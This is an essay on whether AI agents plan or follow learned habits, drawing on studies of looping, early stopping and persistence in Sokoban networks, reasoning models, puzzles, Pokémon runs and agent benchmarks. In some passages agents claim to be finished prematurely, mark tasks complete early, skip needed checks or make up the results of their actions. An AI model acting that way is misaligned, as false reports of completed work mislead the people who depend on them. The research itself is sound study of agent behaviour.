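For the bundle, each move depends on what the agent can see and what it has just done:

*P*(path | bundle) = product over moves of *P*(move | current view, recent moves)

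The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio for the whole path.

The maze with the wasted key illustrates this, using invented figures. Suppose an agent with a habit of opening the first door it reaches while holding a key would waste the key with probability 0.9, while a planner might do so with probability 0.3 on average. The wasted key then favours the habit by a factor of 3. But the agent had already walked past the red gem's door while holding the key. An agent with the habit would do this perhaps 5% of the time and a planner 60%, which favours the planner by a factor of 12. Together, the two observations favour the planner by 4 to 1, and the evidence for the planner comes from before the failure, when the agent walked past a door.

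A more sophisticated habit, such as "walk towards the blue gem and open whatever door is in the way", would do better, because it fits every move in that maze. A planner with a search budget of one situation behaves almost the same way, since it steps towards whatever looks closest to the gem. The two models hardly differ when the budget is that small, so the comparison has to rely on paths where the agent did something that only a longer search would have suggested, such as a detour to collect a key it would need three doors later. If the planner model fits those paths best with a budget near zero, it explains the agent's behaviour little better than the habit does.

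Huys and colleagues made this kind of comparison using people's choices between slot machines. One model looked ahead to what each choice might lead to. The other was a simple learning rule that updated its estimate of each machine after each result, without looking ahead. Each had two adjustable numbers, so neither had an advantage from extra flexibility. The look-ahead model assigned people's choices a probability of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for the simple rule and 0.37 for chance.

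A gap of 0.06 adds up over many choices. If the figures hold for a typical choice, each choice favours looking ahead by a factor of 0.54 / 0.48 = 1.125, and a hundred choices favour it by about 130,000 to 1. These factors can be multiplied, unlike those for a hundred loops by one agent, because each model predicts every choice given the earlier ones, so each choice counts only for the evidence it adds. The result compares only these two models. It is strong evidence against one simple learning rule, but it doesn't show how well a larger collection of learned responses would have predicted the choices.

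The main obstacle for a language-model agent is writing down that larger collection. Nobody can list the responses such an agent has learned, and a heuristics model that may contain any response fits every path equally well, like the planner that ignores its reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. A researcher could instead estimate the agent's habits from its behaviour on tasks close to its training, fix them, and use both models to predict what it does on unfamiliar tasks. The planner model would likewise have to keep the goal and search budget inferred from the familiar tasks.

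## What does getting stuck in a loop show?

A program can easily detect a loop by checking whether the same position or stretch of text has come back. Explaining the loop is harder, because a system can repeat itself when it needs more time to compute, when it has no record of where it has been, when it can't see the way out, or when nothing it does will help. Researchers have traced loops in several AI systems to causes as different as these, most successfully when they could change one condition and see whether the loop stopped.

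### Walking in circles to gain time

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on levels with four boxes. The network sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started before it pushes a box, and they investigated this odd behaviour.

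The network has 1.29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of what a large language model has. For each move, it passes a picture of the grid through three layers three times. It also carries some internal activity from one move to the next, so a calculation can continue while the player walks. It learned by trial and error over two billion moves. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 points for every step, so walking in a circle lowered its score without changing anything on the board.

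Guez and colleagues had already shown that a network of this design solves more levels if it can process the opening picture several times before it moves. Taufeeque and colleagues call these repeats thinking steps. Six of them raised their network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. On the levels it solved only with the extra thinking, the network otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The team suspected that circling gave the network the same kind of extra time.

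To check this, the researchers needed to see the network's plan, so they trained a probe, a simple model that reads one kind of information from a network's internal activity. The probe predicted which way a box would next move from each square. Together, these predictions trace a route for every box. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

A plan that a probe can read might still be a by-product with no influence on the moves. To test this, the team edited the network's activity until the probe read a different direction. The box then went the new way in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Similar edits to the player's predicted path changed its movement only 7.1% of the time. The network seems to base its moves mainly on its planned routes for the boxes. Bush and colleagues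 found similar plans in the same type of network at about the same time.

The probe also let the team measure how good the plans were, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong predictions and missed moves. On hard levels, plans scored 51 at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at matching moments outside circles. During circles the score rose by 0.96 points per step, and outside them by 0.60. This comparison is suggestive, but a poor plan has more room to improve, so plans might have improved faster at those moments even without the circling. The team's interventions are better evidence:

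- When they forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the circles in the first five moves disappeared.
- When they made it think in place for exactly as long as a circle would have taken, it then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in 60% or more of the levels.
- When they retrained it with a waiting move that cost less than walking, it waited more often the cheaper waiting was. The total number of steps it spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

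In the earlier worked example, loops that stopped once an agent had more time to think favoured a bounded optimizer by six to one. The Sokoban network comes close to that case. A second type of network keeps no internal activity between moves. It also forms a plan, but works it out from scratch at every move, so circling would not improve the plan.

The circling may still be a learned heuristic. The team trained another probe to detect whether the network was in a circle. It scored 31, not far above the 13 it would get by always answering yes, so the network apparently has no clear internal record that it is circling. Training may have reinforced a tendency to walk around while the plan was poor because levels went better afterwards. A bounded optimizer needs rules like this one, which take little computation, to decide when to stop and think.

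### Other loops in the same network

The network also walks in circles after it has made a level unsolvable, and does so until the time limit. Extra thinking can't help it at that point, but circling is no worse than anything else it could do, because it loses 0.1 points on every step regardless. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't count circles after the last box placement, because the totals would otherwise have depended largely on how long they let each level run.

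A third kind of loop does look like a planning mistake. In one training level, the network pushes a box onto a target, takes it off, pushes a second box onto the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. The team compares this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem from 1973. Planning programs that finish one part of a goal before starting the next fail on it because completing one part undoes another. Such loops are rare in this network. Even this one is weak evidence that the network lacks a planning process, since programs that were certainly planning had the same trouble.

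All three loops come from one network with one goal, and an observer who only counted repeated positions would put them in the same category.

At first, it was unclear whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several possible plans. In 2024, the team concluded with low confidence that it does not. They found no internal activity that tracked the value of competing plans. The levels on which the network needed more thinking steps also did not match those on which A\*, a standard search program, had to examine more positions.

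Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised this picture in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which examined the same network more closely. They found that parts of its internal state each represent one direction of movement. High activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network's learned connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens it, which lets another route emerge. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

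This process builds partial plans, drops the bad ones and selects among the rest, so it is close to search as defined earlier. It judges routes crudely, without measuring their length, and tends to pick whichever connects to a target first. The result gives good reason to call this network a bounded optimizer within Sokoban. It does not show that loops in language-model agents also give them more time to think, and the best-studied loops in language models have another cause.

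### Models that repeat their own text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Some get stuck and write the same passage over and over. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in several open models, using problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

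How often a model loops depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the next token to which it assigns the highest probability, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, some much more than others.

| Model and problems | Responses that looped at low temperature |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
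| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion parameters | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, on the 20 hardest problems | 51% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, on the 20 easiest problems | 13% |

The most informative comparison is between OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ-32B, which wrote the text OpenThinker3 learned from. If OpenThinker3 had learned that text's patterns perfectly, it would loop about as rarely as QwQ-32B. It loops more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in what it learned, and they propose two ways such errors could cause loops.

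One begins with a useful step that is hard to learn. Suppose that the right next step depends on the problem, and that there are *n* possible steps. In the training text, the writer takes the right step with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise restates a known fact, with probability *p*. Restating is easy to learn because it is an option in every problem. If the student can't tell which problem calls for which step, it predicts the text best by matching the overall frequencies:

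*P*(restate) = *p*

*P*(each useful step) = (1 − *p*) / *n*

With *p* = 0.3 and five possible steps, the student gives restating a probability of 0.3 and each useful step 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The teacher made progress 70% of the time, but at temperature zero the student never does, because restating is always its most probable option. The student gets stuck this way whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*. For *p* = 0.3 that is about 2.3, so it gets stuck when there are three or more useful steps that it can't tell apart.

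Raising the temperature breaks this loop but doesn't correct the error. At temperature 1, the student takes the right step on 14% of its attempts. If every other choice brings it back to the same decision, it needs about seven attempts on average (1 / 0.14), whereas the teacher needs 1.4. This fits Pipis and colleagues' observation that small models write longer responses than their teachers even at temperatures where loops have mostly disappeared.

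One test of this idea used a network of about 85 million parameters, trained to find its way through simple maps. Each map has a starting point, a hub and five branches, with the goal at the end of one branch. The walks in the training data moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Networks of this type have great difficulty learning which branch to take at the hub. At temperature zero, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, whereas picking a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. On maps with shorter branches, the model learned to pick the right one and the loops almost disappeared.

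An optimizer that didn't know which branch was right would still try one, because each has a 20% chance of leading to the goal, while going back to the start has no chance. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the loop. The model loops because it picks the most familiar action rather than the most useful one, as a skill bundle would. But the researchers had trained this model only to imitate walks, and they chose the temperature. The result shows how imitation can produce a loop, but it doesn't show how much of a modern agent's behaviour works this way after further training to get results.

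The other proposed mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard. In a second version of the task, the training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that had learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and they tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the start. At temperature zero, even a tiny preference decides every choice. The model went down its most-visited branch nearly 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures.

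The model may have repeated itself partly by copying its earlier choices from the record of its walk, but copying can't be the whole explanation. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub, but its second choice, which it never took at temperature zero, also stayed the same 60% of the time. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour unvisited branches slightly, the model stopped revisiting branches and reached the goal every time at temperature zero. The network could use its record of where it had been once its training included examples of doing so.

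Both patterns appear in real reasoning. On one problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3 kept restating how to form a two-letter word. Its teacher model made substantial progress when it took over just before the final loop. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3 repeatedly made the same mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again. Pipis and colleagues treat these examples cautiously, because nobody can list every step a real model might take and measure its probability.

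Loops also become harder to leave, because the more a model repeats a passage, the more probability it gives to continuing it. On the maps, this happened even when only one training walk in a thousand looped forever. The model's probability of jumping back to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. A loop that began with a small difference between two probabilities can look completely rigid by the hundredth repetition.

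### One move at a time, with no record

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate planning with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. They gave 50 random puzzles to four models and did not let them write code. GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best when it wrote out a whole solution at once. It solved 30% of the puzzles with a prompt that demonstrated a search procedure and advised it to "keep a small set of seen boards to skip repeats".

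Many attempts failed because a model lost track of the board and made an impossible move. Schepanowski and Ling therefore had a program track the board and list the valid moves. In each call, the model received the current board, this list and the previous move, and answered with the number of the tile to slide. The program slid the tile and called the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. Schepanowski and Ling attribute this to weak planning and a failure to follow the prompt's rules.

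The loops may also have come from a lack of memory. Every call started afresh, with no list of the boards already visited and no record of the reasoning behind earlier moves, so the model could not have known if a board came back after twenty moves. The prompt prohibited undoing the previous move but gave the model no way to avoid older boards. Search programs often keep a record of the positions they have examined, partly to avoid loops.

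Missing memory can't be the whole cause either. A perfect planner could solve the puzzle without any record, because each move would bring the board one step closer to the solution and no board would repeat. The loops therefore show that GPT-5-Thinking did not work out a full solution on each call. A planner that looks only a few moves ahead may reach a board from which every promising move eventually leads back to it. With a record, it could try something else, but without one it will probably make the same choice again. This kind of loop requires both limited foresight and missing memory, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

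Loops of fewer than 12 moves would count against the models more clearly than longer ones. Returning to an earlier board without directly undoing a move takes at least 12 moves, with the gap going three times round a two-by-two block. Any shorter loop must include a direct reversal, which the prompt forbade and which the model had enough information to avoid. Schepanowski and Ling counted every return to an earlier board as a loop. Sorting these loops by length would show how many could be due to missing memory.

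The fall from 30% to zero also exaggerates the effect of working one move at a time, because the prompts differed. The one-move prompt didn't demonstrate search. With a similarly bare prompt, GPT-5-Thinking had solved only about 8% of the puzzles (four of 50) when it wrote out whole solutions. Its best result, 68%, came when it had the search prompt, up to three further attempts from the last valid board, and feedback that included the length of the shortest solution. These solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

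By contrast, in 68% of its trials with the same limited information, the smaller model GPT-5-mini made 50 valid moves without returning to an earlier board. But it was no better at planning. It averaged nearly 47 moves per puzzle and ended only about six steps closer to the goal, by a rough measure of the tiles' distance from their places, while GPT-5-Thinking made better progress in fewer moves. Avoiding loops is poor evidence of planning because a system that moves without direction may rarely revisit a board, and consistently preferring certain moves can easily lead a system back to the same one.

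A follow-up experiment could separate the two causes by adding a list of visited boards to each call and changing nothing else. If GPT-5-Thinking then solved a fair share of the puzzles, missing memory was the main obstacle. If it stopped looping but wandered like GPT-5-mini, its planning was too weak.

### Claude's year in Pokémon

The longest public record of an AI agent getting stuck comes from a livestream of Anthropic's Claude models playing *Pokémon Red*, which David Hershey of Anthropic started in early 2025. In this children's game, the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and wins battles. Claude looks at screenshots and presses buttons. It also keeps notes in files, because its input can't hold the whole history of the game.

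Julian Bradshaw described Claude's early attempts at the game in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get through a cave called Mt. Moon. It generally walked in loops there, tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten and felt along solid walls for exits. That run ended because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that it was stuck in "an endless loop of bad decision making". In the next run, Claude lost a battle and reappeared outside the cave. It concluded that it had already got through and deleted its notes on the route.

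A friend of Bradshaw's blamed a lack of "executive function", the ability to set priorities and keep several goals in mind. One reader objected that children get stuck in the same way, and recalled being unable as a child to leave the first room of the game, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down. The reader suggested treating memory, vision and executive function as separate problems, and guessed that Claude's executive function was not especially bad. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On getting unstuck* disagreed, arguing that Claude must have some unusual deficiency if it did worse than most small children.

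Later versions of Claude offer some evidence, because they improved at some things faster than others. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (Bradshaw and a friend, 2026) describes where each version got stuck before Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

| Place | Version | Time stuck | Apparent obstacle | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silph Co., a large office building | Opus 4.5 | About 50,000 steps | Overlooked or ignored items on the floor, including the key card it needed | Picked up the card on one trip, for no clear reason |
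| Cinnabar Mansion | Opus 4.5 | About 112,000 steps | Could not work out which switches moved which barriers, and wrote errors in its notes | Found the key after long trial and error |
| Victory Road, a cave with boulder puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Months | Did not recognize the floor switches that the boulders had to press | Never did; Opus 4.7 recognized the switches |

If a viewer who commented on the post is right, the loop in the last row came from poor reasoning and lost memory as much as from the poor vision that seems to explain it. By the viewer's account, Opus 4.6 could see that the switch tile looked different from its surroundings, but usually dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

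An earlier loop also shows that an agent can sometimes escape without better vision. Opus 4.5 spent about four days circling the outside of a gym, looking for a way in, although the tree it had to cut down was in plain view. It gave up, completed another part of the game and found the tree almost as soon as it came back. Its vision hadn't changed, so something in its recent history, such as a fixed belief that there must be an open path, had probably kept it from noticing the tree. Papailiopoulos's research agents likewise did better when they periodically restarted with an empty history.

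Opus 4.7's success is hard to attribute to one improvement because several things changed at once. Hershey had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and he let Claude press more buttons per turn. Bradshaw and the friend note that Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, and they doubt that the saved screenshots were decisive. Luck may also have helped, because in this run Claude never had a creature that could use Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets its puzzles. Viewers say that earlier versions often used Dig when they were confused and lost hours of progress. Nobody has reported running the older models with the newer tools, which would show how much the model itself had improved.

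Opus 4.7 also seemed quicker to notice that something wasn't working and try something else. That helped within a single puzzle, but viewers saw it abandon caves it could have finished and travel back and forth between half-completed tasks. A stronger tendency to give up would break many loops even if planning hadn't improved.

### Why finishing the game is weak evidence

Players rarely lose progress in *Pokémon Red*. After losing a battle, a player returns to an earlier location but keeps their badges and key items. A player who keeps trying things will therefore tend to advance, even with a poor plan.

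Suppose a game has ten stages and a player passes each with a probability of 0.1 per attempt. If the game saves progress after every stage, the player needs 10 / 0.1 = 100 attempts on average. If any failure sends the player back to the beginning, the average is about 11 billion. The player is equally skilled in both games, but would finish only the first. Sokoban is more like the second, since one wrong push can ruin all earlier progress.

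Claude Opus 4.5 benefited from this leniency. On its first visit to an area called the Safari Zone, it left behind an item that it would later need to move boulders. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026) calls this a clear failure of long-term planning, but the item was still there when Claude went back for it many thousands of steps later. Viewers repeatedly declared the run doomed, and each time Claude stumbled into a solution because it kept going.

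Persistence alone is not enough to finish the game. A friend quoted in Bradshaw's first post said that random button presses could do it, but Bradshaw later corrected this because the recorded attempts had involved some human direction. Commenters pointed out that pure chance would take absurdly long to get through the game's bottlenecks, so finishing the game rules out blind chance. Claude had also learned the broad plot and the location of many items from walkthroughs in its training data. A large set of learned responses, some memorized facts and a lot of persistence might therefore be enough.

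Newer results support the same conclusion. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that a system which only picks from a list of choices finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon Rojo* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished a remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, on its own. The blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* describes that run as using vision alone, whereas Hershey's public starter code also gives Claude information from the game's memory. Finishing with better vision and fewer aids is more impressive, but the game is still just as forgiving.

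### What separated the causes

The Sokoban and map studies identified causes because researchers could change time, training or randomness separately. The sliding-puzzle study tested the models' planning without memory, so it couldn't separate the effects of the two. In the Pokémon runs, the model, its tools and its luck all changed at once, and the best clue was that the same model failed to enter a gym on one visit but entered it on the next.

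A remedy is useful for diagnosis when it stops one kind of loop but not others. Time to think without moving stops most of the Sokoban network's early circles, but doesn't help once a level is unsolvable. The model on the branching maps had time for many more steps and used them to go back and forth between the start and the hub. A little randomness would get that model out of its loop, but in Sokoban a random push can make the level unsolvable. A list of visited boards might get GPT-5-Thinking out of its loops in the sliding puzzle, but OpenThinker3 wrote the same sentence again even with every earlier repetition in its context.

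## What does giving up early show?

Some agents stop with most of their time unused. Even a system that pursues a goal should stop at some point, when the likely benefit of further work no longer justifies the resources it would use. Observers often conclude from an early stop that nothing drives the agent toward the goal, but the stop is evidence against a bounded optimizer only if an optimizer in the same position would have continued.

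### When stopping makes sense

Suppose an agent works on a problem one hour at a time. It receives a prize if it succeeds and pays a cost for each hour. The simplest rule is to continue as long as

chance of success in the next hour × prize > cost of the hour

Suppose an agent is working for a prize worth 10, each hour of work costs 1, and its chances of success in the first, second and third hours are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The expected gains from those hours are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, so the agent should stop before the third hour, when the gain would be less than the hour's cost. If the prize is worth 30, the third hour's expected gain is 1.5 and the agent should continue. An observer who sees the agent stop after two hours therefore can't conclude that it is half-hearted without knowing how much the prize is worth.

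The rule is based only on the next hour, so it can go wrong when early work improves the chance of success later. Suppose an agent spends its first hour reading the manual, with a 0.05 chance of success, and has a 0.60 chance in the second hour if the first fails. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 1 per hour, an agent following the rule would not start, because the first hour's expected return is only 0.5. But the expected profit from being willing to work both hours is 4.25. The rule also leaves out partial credit, other uses of the agent's time, and anything a failed attempt might reveal about the problem.

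Many long tasks do give partial credit. For these, *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prize with the expected size of the next improvement in the score. The paper proves that looking one step ahead is enough if the chance of an improvement depends only on the time elapsed and never rises, and if improvements do not tend to get larger as the score approaches its ceiling.

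An agent that follows any rule of this kind should work longer for a bigger prize, and give up sooner when time is scarcer or success is less likely. A learned habit of stopping could instead depend on something unrelated to these, such as having just produced a file that looks finished.

### When agents stop

Zheng and colleagues examined 665 runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on AutoLab, a set of 36 tasks such as making software faster or training a model. Each task has a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and a program grades nearly every version the agent saves. In 66% of the runs, the agent decided to stop, typically after about a third of the time allowed.

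The agents tended to stop just after submitting a version, even though that version set a new best score only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. Once the researchers accounted for the timing of submissions, an agent's current score did not help predict whether it would stop. Most of these agents claimed to be finished, and agents checked the clock in only 10% of all runs.

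Stopping early also left the agents with lower scores. Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with runs that kept working, using the same model and task and about the same score at the time of stopping. By the deadline, the runs that kept working had gained another 4.8 points out of 100. On a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, the difference was 7.2 points.

This behavior resembles a habit of submitting work and then stopping, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that has already decided to stop will also submit its work first, so the decision may have led to the submission rather than the reverse. The agents also couldn't see the scores of other runs, which showed how much they could still improve. An optimizer without that information might have stopped too.

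It is harder to explain why an optimizer would stop early when there was no penalty for using more time. It would have to prefer to finish sooner, perhaps because its developers had trained it to finish promptly. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this. It ended 97% of its runs itself, typically after 21% of the time allowed. Of the seven models, it gained the fewest points relative to the time available but the second most relative to the time it worked. The second measure favors models that stop early, because early hours are usually the most productive, but GPT-5.5 still ranked third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early stretch. Its short runs are therefore weak evidence of how well it works before it stops.

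How often agents stop early also varies a lot between tasks. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, 79% of the failed runs timed out and only 19% ended because the agent stopped too soon. Luo and colleagues tested agents on hidden-rule games and found that some submitted their answers too early and others too late. The experiments in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) normally stop an agent after it has used 5 million tokens. When the researchers removed this limit, some agents did much better, so the budget had held them back. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task as complete early in the run, which a shortage of tokens can't explain.

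### Measuring unused ability

An agent that does badly may be trying hard and lack the ability. To separate ability from effort, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far a model uses the abilities it has been shown to possess toward a given goal. They call this capability-conditioned goal-directedness and define it as

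goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

Each score is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by doing as well as those abilities permit.

In one task, the model gets three, four or five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging several readings gives a better estimate.

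Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then calculated the full-ability score by simulating a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. In an invented example, random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm and the model's average 16 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

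Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. In one attempt to build two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued with "However, for now, I'll proceed".

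The longer text of the larger task did not explain the drop. Not every ability suffered, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash stacked blocks about as well within a larger task as when stacking was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below its full ability.

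Both explanations fit these results about equally well. In a skill bundle, a question about a block's height might trigger repeated measuring, while a request for a tower triggers building. A bounded optimizer might save resources by measuring less and accepting a rough estimate when height is only one part of the job. A score of 1 would not distinguish the two either, because a bundle whose learned responses all fit the task would also use its abilities fully.

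Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly. They asked the models to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed when it reached a preset height. A model could then rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on goal-directedness tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models.

The number of times a model measures a single block could be another test, because each further reading adds less information, and a model that keeps measuring might be more determined. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a model can fall into an automatic loop when it has to write the same action repeatedly. The weaker models sometimes did, so the researchers reported the median number of measurements, which a few extreme runs hardly affect. A model rebuilding the falling tower also repeats actions it has just written, so persistence in either test may come from determination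 or from the loops that Pipis and colleagues studied.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, on models that are now several generations old. They also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the results of their actions and were too erratic to evaluate.

### Is there a fact about what an agent wants?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its main example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. Each of these is a different goal, and the same behaviour may fit one well and another badly. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits a particular model of an agent, not an underlying property of the system.

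Rajcic and Søgaard's technical objections mostly concern an earlier measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which is based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal. If the maze contains no cheese, for instance, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that searches. They grant that the measure used by Everitt and colleagues could avoid some of these problems, because it compares what an agent does only with what that agent is able to do.

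How we judge the towers still depends on how we describe the goal. Suppose, in the invented example above, that the model took 4 measurements to build its 16 cm tower, while the simulated builder took 20 to reach 17 cm. If the goal is height alone, the model used half its ability. But if the goal also subtracts 0.1 cm for each measurement, the model scores 15.6 and the simulated builder 15, so taking fewer measurements was the better choice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They measure how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but its training may have given it other goals, such as keeping answers short.

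Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss both papers in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They agree that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent lacks a goal or lacks the ability to achieve it, so they also look for plans inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard also have doubts about that approach, since different systems may pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms.

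Arghal and colleagues also ran behavioural tests that depend less on an exact description of the goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a marked square. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly affect its performance. It always fetched a key when a locked door stood in the way. But when they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This suggests a learned response to keys alongside whatever process got the model to the square.

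Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. That is enough for the question here. A low score for unused ability doesn't show what a model's goals are, but if the score changes when only the wording or the resources the task requires change, that can still support one explanation of the model's behaviour over another.

### Persisting too long

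If language models lacked drive, they should abandon difficult goals sooner than people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a fishing game that Eleanor Holton and colleagues had designed for people. The player chooses crabs, octopuses or fish and tries to fill a net with that animal. The number of each animal on offer changes every turn. Switching to another animal empties the net, but the offers change so much that switching is often the better choice.

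The researchers calculated how much a player would gain by switching at each point. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to switch or carry on. For a perfect player, it is 0. A positive number means the player holds on to a goal too long, and a negative number means the player gives up too soon.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
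| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

People persisted too long, and GPT-5 persisted even longer. Only Centaur, a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, gave up too early, and its behavior was erratic in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30, which was too few switches to calculate its indifference point.

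Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted just as much in the main experiment, where players chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover the recipes. It picked the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right in only 7% of its attempts. Trying the recipes one by one would have worked, because no potion had more than 24 possible recipes and the model had 144 turns, with a full record of its earlier attempts in view. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, the model's success rate rose to 45%.

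That sensitivity to wording is some evidence for a skill bundle, since the change of story altered neither the prize nor the odds. The evidence would be stronger if Claude had been able to reason before answering. The researchers tested step-by-step reasoning only on three other models. All three did better with it, so too little computation may have contributed to Claude's failure. The models' results in the fishing game are also hard to compare with people's, because data from the human experiment were public and Gemini may have learned from them.

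*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that models also persisted in Countdown puzzles, which require combining three to eight numbers into a calculation that equals a target. On the hardest puzzles, in most of the cases where the models should have given up, they gave a wrong answer or kept going without reaching one, even when the researchers had encouraged them to give up. The paper's text puts the rate of giving up without encouragement at zero, but its results list 14% for Qwen3-8B and 8% for Qwen3-14B.

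Most failures were answers that looked valid but contained an error, such as using a number twice. Between 30% and 40% were endless series of new attempts, and simple repetition became rarer as the puzzles got harder. Qwen3-32B's wrong or endless attempts were two to three times as long as its refusals.

A bounded optimizer might persist in the same way. The usual training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. An attempt with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so trying is always worthwhile, however poor the odds. Guan and colleagues also counted a puzzle as beyond a model if the model solved it in no more than half of its attempts. That would include a puzzle with a 40% chance of success, which can be quite sensible to attempt.

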